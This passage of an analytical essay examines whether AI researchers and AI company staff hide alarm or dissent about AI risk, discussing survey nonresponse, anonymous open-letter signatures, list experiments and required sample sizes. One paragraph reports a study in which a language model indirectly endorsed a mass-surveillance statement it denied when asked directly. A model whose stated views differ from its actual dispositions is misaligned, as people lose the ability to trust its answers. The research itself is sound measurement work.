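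O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The 3% is weak support for this, because a researcher who thinks extinction is fairly likely could still write "jobs". Their question about the overall balance of benefits and risks is better evidence. 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or roughly equal the risks, and only 9% said the risks are greater. This is broadly consistent with the optimistic majority in the AI Impacts survey.

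### Who replies

Most people invited to either survey did not respond. AI Impacts got replies from 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, counting the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate for that survey at 4%, which roughly matches the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed. The fairest comparison is probably between the shares of invited people who finished, about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues.

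A low response rate does no harm if the people who reply have the same views as everyone else. Suppose, however, that worried researchers are k times as likely to reply as unworried ones. Then:

true share = reported share / [reported share + k × (1 − reported share)]

If 40% of respondents are worried, and worried researchers are three times as likely to reply as others (k = 3), the true share is 0.40 / (0.40 + 3 × 0.60), or about 18%. For example, if 20,000 researchers are invited and about 3,640 of them are worried, a third of the worried replying gives about 1,200 responses, and 11% of the other 16,360 replying gives about 1,800. Worried people then make up 40% of the 3,000 responses but only 18% of those invited, even though every respondent told the truth.

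The error in this example is 22 points, more than twice the average gap in list experiments, and hiding people's answers wouldn't reduce it. Smaller differences in willingness to reply also matter. If worried researchers are 1.5 times as likely to reply as others, a reported 40% corresponds to a true share of 31%. If they are only half as likely to reply, perhaps because they are busy or distrust surveys, it corresponds to 57%.

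*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event started, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5%, whereas the average among AI researchers had been 16.2%. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, since few people who dismiss the risk would go to a talk about it. The paper also lists other reasons, including changes to the question and two more years of AI progress.

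AI Impacts thinks its own survey is much less biased than that, for several reasons. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

People who work on AI safety were probably keener to reply, but there aren't many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of these people were worried and were three times as likely to reply as other researchers, correcting for this would lower the share of worried researchers only from a reported 40% to about 36%.

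AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about such machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers didn't produce the headline result. It's weaker evidence that these respondents have a real opinion, because 5% may be what people write when something seems unlikely but possible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found, in a separate survey, that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned.

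The critics mostly worry about who doesn't take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined the survey after looking at the questions. AI Impacts says that about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them were unworried, including them would lower a reported 40% to 34%. That calculation leaves out anyone who recognized the organizers and never opened the survey. In what it describes as an informal test, AI Impacts tried different names and logos on its 2022 invitations and saw no clear effect on response rates.

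O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the survey's framing. They point out that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and hides the variety of their concerns. The objection about variety is fair if people quote only the extinction figures. But a researcher who thinks the risk is negligible can enter zero, so the format doesn't force anyone to sound alarmed.

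A threefold difference in response rates seems too large for a survey with such a vague invitation. A ratio of up to 1.5 is more plausible, and it would mean that the true share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance in 2023 was about 30% to 40%. Even with a ratio of 3, the share would be 17% to 26%, depending on the question. A substantial minority of AI researchers therefore probably saw a serious risk of catastrophe and were willing to say so in a confidential survey.

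More researchers may favor a slowdown now. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced models. Here too, if supporters of a slowdown were three times as likely as other researchers to reply, a reported 50% would correspond to a true share of 25%.

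### What AI company staff have signed

These surveys mostly reached academics. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and the rest worked in industry or government. Most of what we know about the views of staff at leading AI companies comes from statements they have signed or things they have told reporters.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. Some signers said they feared retaliation. According to The Hill, six of the 13 signed anonymously.

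They had some reason for caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreement.

The next large letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", appeared in February 2026 during a dispute between AI companies and the US military. Staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half of the signatures were anonymous when the letter had just over 450. The total later reached nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's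 *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

"Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28, 2026. Its signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. A copy of the signature list that the GitHub user akrolsmir made that day (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, of which 267 (24%) are anonymous. The entries include 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September about 1,400 people had signed, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

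| Letter | Request addressed to | Signatures when counted | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI companies | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Just over 450 | About half |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US government | 1,134 | 267 (24%) |

### What an anonymous signature reveals

An anonymous signature shows that someone agrees with a letter and prefers not to say so under their own name. They may fear their employer, but they may also want to avoid online abuse or value their privacy.

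We can't infer from the anonymous share how many people agree with a letter but didn't sign it, because it is a share of signers, not of staff. If 300 of a company's 4,000 employees sign by name and 100 sign anonymously, the anonymous share is 25%, whether 50 or 3,000 of the remaining 3,600 agree with the letter. The people with the most to lose may not trust even an anonymous list, so the letter with the most frightened supporters could have a low anonymous share.

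Anonymous signatures are somewhat encouraging for confidential surveys. The organizers of "We Will Not Be Divided" verified that signers worked at the two companies, so people who withheld their names from the public had to trust the organizers. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". More than 200 people were apparently willing to reveal where they stood as long as nobody published their names, so they would probably also have shared their views in a survey they trusted.

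A smaller share of signers may have stayed anonymous on "Pacing the Frontier" because signing it meant agreeing in public with their own leaders. Fortune (2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of the company's cofounders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also published a supportive statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. In terms of the four conditions for misreporting, employers could see a public signature but had no obvious reason to punish it.

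This makes the letter poor evidence that staff can safely voice alarm their employer doesn't share. An Anthropic employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated might even feel pressure to sign because the chief executive and much of the team have, and so hide their dissent. Nobody knows how common this is. The statement was also easy to agree with because it asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, so people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and at 50% could both sign it honestly.

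The three letters differ in too many ways for us to prove that employers' attitudes explain the shares of signers who stayed anonymous. The topics were different, and Google staff supplied most of the signatures on the military letter but only a sixth of those on "Pacing the Frontier". Right to Warn had only 13 signers, so two people choosing differently about anonymity would have moved its share by 15 points. Still, we would expect this pattern if people mainly want anonymity when they criticize or press their employer, and less when they say that AI is dangerous.

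Two AI company employees have also spoken publicly about risk without leaving their jobs first. Fortune reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had publicly cited a roughly 10% risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote under her own name that the industry needed to slow down.

The harsher criticism of executives has come mostly from anonymous sources. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how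 severe the risks are, and some feared their leaders would put profits first.

This is credible evidence that some staff are more critical in private than in public. It is weak evidence of how many, because "many employees" could mean 5% or 60%, and because reporters look for people with concerns, who are also more willing to talk.

Events that autumn may have made staff more careful. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three dispute this, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. The article argues for the researchers' side, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But employees act on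 what they think happened, and some will have concluded that talking to outsiders is risky.

### An anonymous survey of AI company staff

A survey could improve on letters and leaks by asking people who wouldn't otherwise speak up. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a survey. It has promised a report, but no results had appeared by early December 2026.

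The questions cover whether people know of concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their company handles such concerns. The answers could help explain why staff stay silent but won't measure how much alarm they hide.

Nonresponse could also be a bigger problem here than in the AI Impacts survey. A whistleblower group can't easily hide its interest, and employees with something to report have more reason to spend 15 minutes on its questions. If employees who were afraid to raise concerns were five times as likely to take part as their colleagues, and 60% of respondents said they were afraid, the true share would be about 23%.

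AIWI has to check that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It relies partly on how it recruits people and partly on questions that only insiders could answer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page but also says there that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but reading both might still deter a nervous employee from responding.

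## How much hidden alarm or hidden dissent about AI risk should one expect?

No list experiment on people's views about AI risk seems to have appeared by December 2026. In the nearest ones, Nguyen and Goto estimated cheating with ChatGPT, and Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, tested language models instead of people.

Chupilkin gave three models four statements with obvious answers, such as "The Earth is flat" and "Dolphins are mammals", and asked how many they agreed with. Half of the runs included a contentious fifth statement. Adding "Mass surveillance can sometimes be justified" raised the count for all three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never agreed with that statement when asked directly. Adding a false statement about where the Sun rises did not change the counts. A study of people could copy this placebo check, but it would need a different list to hide their answers.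 Two of the four original statements are obviously true, so a person who answers "three" reveals that they agree with the fifth.

For people, then, we have to rely on testimony about what they say in private and on indirect questions about other subjects.

### Claims of hidden alarm

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, has claimed that politicians are more alarmed about AI in private than in public. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping out humanity in as little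 as three years. Soares also writes that members of Congress had privately praised his forthcoming book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that none would endorse it publicly.

We can't tell from this how many officials are alarmed. Most of those asked about the book declined to comment, and the ones who praised it may be unusual. A politician can also like a book without wanting to be publicly linked to one with that title. Soares says he has also heard the objection that officials may just be saying what their supporters want to hear. If so, the official at dinner was exaggerating to please Soares, who was the social referent.

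Soares thinks people hold back because they overestimate the bad consequences of speaking up. Of the roughly seven national security professionals asked about the book, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. If he is right, the fear is mistaken, but it would still bias a survey, because misreporting depends on what respondents believe will happen. Readers of the essay disagreed about how common the problem is. One knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials for the reasons Soares gave, another knew few people who consistently spoke with conviction, and a third regretted having been too cautious.

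Others have said that people at AI companies play down the risk in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He then told the BBC that people still at Anthropic were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has said that many people in big companies are "downplaying the risk publicly", according to Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*. He named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as an exception.

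The most systematic testimony comes from Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report on AI risk for the US State Department. Its staff spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that many employees who shared concerns thought they would probably lose their influence over key decisions if they went public. That gives them a good reason to keep quiet in public, but not to lie in an anonymous survey.

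All of these claims concern the gap between public and private statements, not false answers in confidential surveys.

Some of the alarm is public. In the warning mentioned earlier, a reply to Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, describes warnings from several current and former employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

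An Anthropic employee who thinks AI is dangerous therefore agrees with what their managers say in public. Employees have more reason to hide the belief that Anthropic is acting recklessly. Coxon said so only on the day of resigning. A survey that asks about the danger in general could find almost no hidden alarm even if staff are hiding a good deal of criticism of the company.

### Claims of hidden dissent

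Stanciuc concludes from the exchange between Coxon and Hubinger that everyone involved appears to believe the risk is real. Two researchers' views can't establish that, but if most of their colleagues do believe it, those who doubt it have a reason to hide their doubts.

Members of the AI safety community have described this kind of pressure. One skeptic in effective altruism, a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety, wrote of feeling uneasy about social pressure to accept an argument by Soares. Soares argued that a common way of estimating the risk, multiplying the probabilities of several necessary steps, is biased. The skeptic preferred to give this argument only some weight. The skeptic reported feeling pressure but did not report giving in to it, and published the doubts.

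Some outsiders make a cruder version of the claim, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. According to Axios, many people dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. That motive could explain what some executives say, but it's a poor explanation for Coxon, who left the industry, or for people who voiced the same fears long before they had shares to sell. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei and many others had been giving its reporters similar warnings for years.

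There is less evidence of hidden dissent than of hidden alarm. We can't infer much from this about which is more common, because journalists seek out frightened insiders and rarely ask members of safety organizations whether they are privately unworried.

### From an average to odds

Blair and colleagues pooled experiments on subjects where underreporting was expected, and the results can be used to estimate the bias on a new subject. The average underreporting was 3.5 points, with a 95% prediction interval from 26 points under to 19 points over. If the true biases follow a bell curve, this 45-point interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 11.5 points.

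Ten points of underreporting is then (10 − 3.5) / 11.5 = 0.57 standard deviations above the average, and 29% of a bell curve lies beyond that. The same calculation gives an 8% chance of more than 20 points and a 1% chance of more than 30. (The 29% is slightly higher than the 28% given earlier for past experiments, because a prediction also has to allow for uncertainty about the average and the spread.)

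These odds apply to AI risk only if we have no particular reason to think it more or less sensitive than the subjects in the collection. They also take the list estimates at face value, which could mislead in either direction:

- Flawed lists add to the spread. If they account for half of the variance, the standard deviation of the real biases is about 8 points. The chance of more than 10 points of underreporting falls to 21%, and the chance of more than 20 falls to 2%.
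- Some people hide their answers on the list too. If lists uncover only half of the bias, every figure doubles, and there is a 45% chance of more than 10 points and a 29% chance of more than 20.

The second error matters more for anyone worried about a large hidden majority, but it seems less likely for an opinion about AI than for tax evasion in Kampala, where the list experiment detected only about a third of the underreporting.

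### From points to people

A bias of 5 points can mean that hardly anyone is hiding their view or that most of those who hold it are. If nobody falsely claims to be alarmed, the true share is the reported share plus the hidden points, and:

fraction of holders who hide = hidden points / (reported share + hidden points)

The two largest surveys of AI researchers give very different starting points for this calculation. About 3% of respondents in the London survey named existential risk as their main worry, while about 40% in the AI Impacts survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing something like extinction. The table also includes a starting point of 10%, which is roughly the London figure if we count related worries.

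| Reported share | 5 hidden points | 10 hidden points | 20 hidden points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | True share 8%, 63% of holders hide | 13%, 77% hide | 23%, 87% hide |
| 10% | 15%, 33% hide | 20%, 50% hide | 30%, 67% hide |
| 40% | 45%, 11% hide | 50%, 20% hide | 60%, 33% hide |

If the 40% figure were five points too low, only one in nine worried researchers would have denied their worry. The same error in the 3% figure would mean that five in eight wrote down some other worry, in a survey that they filled in alone for a university. That would be about twice the rate at which female soldiers who smoked denied smoking. Karanam, who sorted most of the London answers, notes that existential risk was not among the top ten concerns. Five more points would only bring it level with misinformation and jobs.

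A bell curve also describes the possible bias poorly when very few people report something. If 3% report it, overreporting can account for at most 3 percentage points, yet 29% of the curve lies beyond that limit.

It may therefore be safer to carry over the fraction of people who hide their views than the bias in percentage points. About a quarter of nonvoters in New Zealand and London claimed to have voted. If a quarter of worried researchers hid their worry, a reported 3% would mean that 4% were actually worried, and a reported 40% would mean that 53% were. Hiding at that rate could conceal a narrow majority, but a view that very few researchers reported would still be rare.

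A bias of a few percentage points can also hide a large share of dissenters. Suppose 90% of a safety organization's members say that AI could well cause a catastrophe. If that figure is 5 points too high, 15% of members really doubt the claim, and a third of them are pretending to agree. If it is 10 points too high, 20% doubt the claim, and half of them are pretending. Doubters in a group that looks nearly unanimous may therefore rarely hear from one another.

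### Choosing the comparison

We can make a better estimate than the overall average if AI risk clearly resembles some of the subjects more than others. The table gives the odds for several comparisons, calculated in the same way from the published averages and prediction intervals. The first four rows cover underreporting or gaps in general, and the last covers people who claim more support for a regime than they feel.

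| Comparison | Average gap in points | Chance of more than 10 | More than 20 | More than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-gay prejudice | 1 | 20% | 4% | Under 1% |
| All subjects with expected underreporting | 3.5 | 29% | 8% | 1% |
| All list experiments, Junkermann and colleagues | 8.5 | 44% | 12% | 2% |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 8 | 43% | 16% | 3% |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 14 | 62% | 34% | 13% |

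The chance of a gap above 20 points ranges from 4% to 34%, depending on the choice. Gaps above 30 points are unlikely in every row.

The case for the top row is that views about AI are opinions, they are legal to hold, and most of the people in question live in democracies. Opinions on same-sex marriage and Donald Trump showed no clear bias even though researchers had good reasons to expect one. However, some opinions in democracies do show a gap, especially when they concern the workplace. *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments* (Listo, Muñoz and Sansone, 2025) used two lists per question with a large national sample in Chile and found that people underreported their discomfort with gay people at work.

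We can use an average over all sensitive subjects without deciding what AI risk resembles. Blair and colleagues call such an average the best guess "absent additional contextual information". But we do have information about who is answering, and it suggests that the direction of the bias differs from person to person.

The argument for using the last two rows is that some employers want a particular answer and can punish people who give a different one. But an employer can't imprison anyone, and a dissatisfied AI researcher can usually find another job. Nearly all the experiments on regime support were also done face to face, while a survey of researchers would almost certainly be online. The 14 points are therefore better treated as a bad case than as a forecast.

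#### An academic outside the companies

A professor who answers an AI Impacts survey may consider what other computer scientists would think, but they have no way of learning the answer. It's also unclear which answer they would prefer. Blair and colleagues point out that people may hide a view in some circles and flaunt it in others, and the belief that AI could cause extinction is such a view within computer science. Even if the answer became known, the wrong one would cause mild embarrassment, not the loss of tenure.

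The natural comparison is with contested opinions in democracies. On that basis, a few percentage points of hidden alarm would be unsurprising, as would a few points of hidden dissent among academics whose close colleagues work on safety. The two could partly cancel out in the overall result. More than 10 points either way would be surprising but, given the odds in the first row, not astonishing.

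#### An employee of an AI company

An employee answering a survey would most obviously worry about their employer's reaction. Bursztyn and colleagues list threats to employment among the material harms that lead people to misreport, and recommend the strongest anonymity protections where people fear such harms. If outside researchers run the survey and ask for few personal details, the employee may believe that the employer can't learn the answer. If the company runs it, or the employee suspects a leak, the employee will believe that the employer could learn the answer, which meets the second condition for misreporting.

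Which answer seems socially acceptable depends on the question and on whose opinion the respondent cares about. Axios describes a typical Anthropic employee as someone who spends nights and weekends discussing with like-minded people how AI could cure cancer or destroy humankind. This is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement, but in such a workplace an employee who isn't worried might hide it. The employee may also care about the opinions of people who want opposite answers, such as a safety-minded manager and an investor who dislikes headlines about extinction. Blair and colleagues note that this can push answers in both directions.

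For a question about the danger of AI in general, the pooled estimate of 6 to 9 points is a reasonable guess, though employees could instead overstate their concern at a company whose leaders voice alarm. An estimate of 8 to 14 points seems more realistic for a question such as "Should your company stop training more powerful models?", because answering yes means opposing the employer's main business.

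#### A member of a safety organization

In communities focused on AI risk, the likely bias is hidden dissent. Members' colleagues, funders and often friends clearly want them to take the danger seriously, and a member who stops doing so might lose a job, a grant or a social circle. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in an organization with thirty staff, where a few details can identify anyone.

On the other hand, many people in this community admire those who change their minds in public, and a skeptic can gain attention by arguing against the consensus. Openly disagreeing about the size of the risk also seems much easier than saying the whole effort is a mistake. The students in Braghieri's experiment, who faced nothing worse than social disapproval, shifted their public answers only slightly.

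The pooled 6 to 9 points are also a fair starting point for hidden dissent, but larger values deserve more weight if the question asks whether the organization's work is worth doing. A list experiment would miss any doubts that members haven't admitted to themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest forgiving wording for such cases. For example, a question could open with the statement that many people who work on AI safety sometimes doubt whether the danger is real.

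### How large the missing study would have to be

A list experiment on AI risk would need a precise sensitive item that matches an existing direct question. The item could be "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction" to measure alarm, or "The AI safety community exaggerates the risk of extinction" to measure dissent. The other items should also be opinions about AI, so that the sensitive one doesn't stand out. They should include two opinions that few people would hold together, such as support for the free release of powerful models and support for strict secrecy.

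The variance formulas given earlier tell us how many people would have to answer. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the gap must be 2.8 times its standard error. (That is 1.96 for the usual test of significance plus 0.84 for the 80%.) With the typical values of 3.35 for the list and 0.24 for the direct question, a gap of 10 points requires:

number of people = (2.8 / 0.10)² × (3.35 + 0.24) = 784 × 3.59 ≈ 2,800

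Miller's design gives each person two lists, which halves the 3.35 and reduces the required sample to about 1,500 people. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many people, because the formula squares the gap.

Choosing the harmless items carefully also helps. The last column of the table assumes that doing so halves the list variance again when everyone gets two lists, which may be optimistic.

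| Gap to detect | One list each | Two lists each | Two lists, well-chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11,300 | 6,000 | 3,400 |
| 10 points | 2,800 | 1,500 | 850 |
| 20 points | 700 | 380 | 210 |

A study of academics is feasible. AI Impacts got 2,778 responses in 2023 and the London team analyzed 4,260, so either could have detected a 10-point gap with a single list. With two lists, they could have detected gaps of about 7 and 6 points respectively, close to the average gap we expect on sensitive subjects. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take 6,000 respondents, which means inviting about 43,000 people at AI Impacts' 14% completion rate, or 120,000 at the London team's 5%.

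Company staff are harder to recruit. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures from four companies on its first day, and signing a letter takes less time than filling in a questionnaire. At a completion rate of 14%, researchers would need to invite nearly 11,000 employees to get 1,500 answers. Results for a single company would be much less precise. Even if all 533 signers from Anthropic took part, two lists would reliably detect only gaps of 17 points or more, and signers would be the wrong people to ask because they have already put their concern on record.

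Hidden views would be even harder to detect in the safety community. A list experiment with two lists and 300 respondents could reliably detect only gaps between stated and private views above 22 points, and in an organization of 30 people the gap would have to be about 70 points. Surveying every member wouldn't solve this, because most of the noise comes from the harmless items and the random assignment of lists, which affect even a complete sample.

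Adding a placebo list would require a larger sample. Suppose the researchers also ask, both directly and with lists, whether people find AI useful for writing email. The gap between the direct and list answers would be as noisy as the gap for AI risk, so the difference between the two gaps would have twice the variance of either one. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 3,000 people, each given two lists.

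In small groups, changing who can see the answers may work better than hiding them among other items. Blair and colleagues recommend secret ballots and similar arrangements where they are practical and the respondent mainly fears an interviewer or bystander, because they reduce bias without adding noise. Researchers could randomly send half of a company's staff an ordinary confidential questionnaire and the other half a version run by an outside university that collects no job titles or other identifying details. On a question that divides people evenly, about 780 respondents in total would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between the versions. Employees who distrust both versions would give the same false answer to either, so a difference would reveal only some of the hidden alarm or dissent, and finding no difference could mean that employees answered honestly or that they trusted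 neither version.
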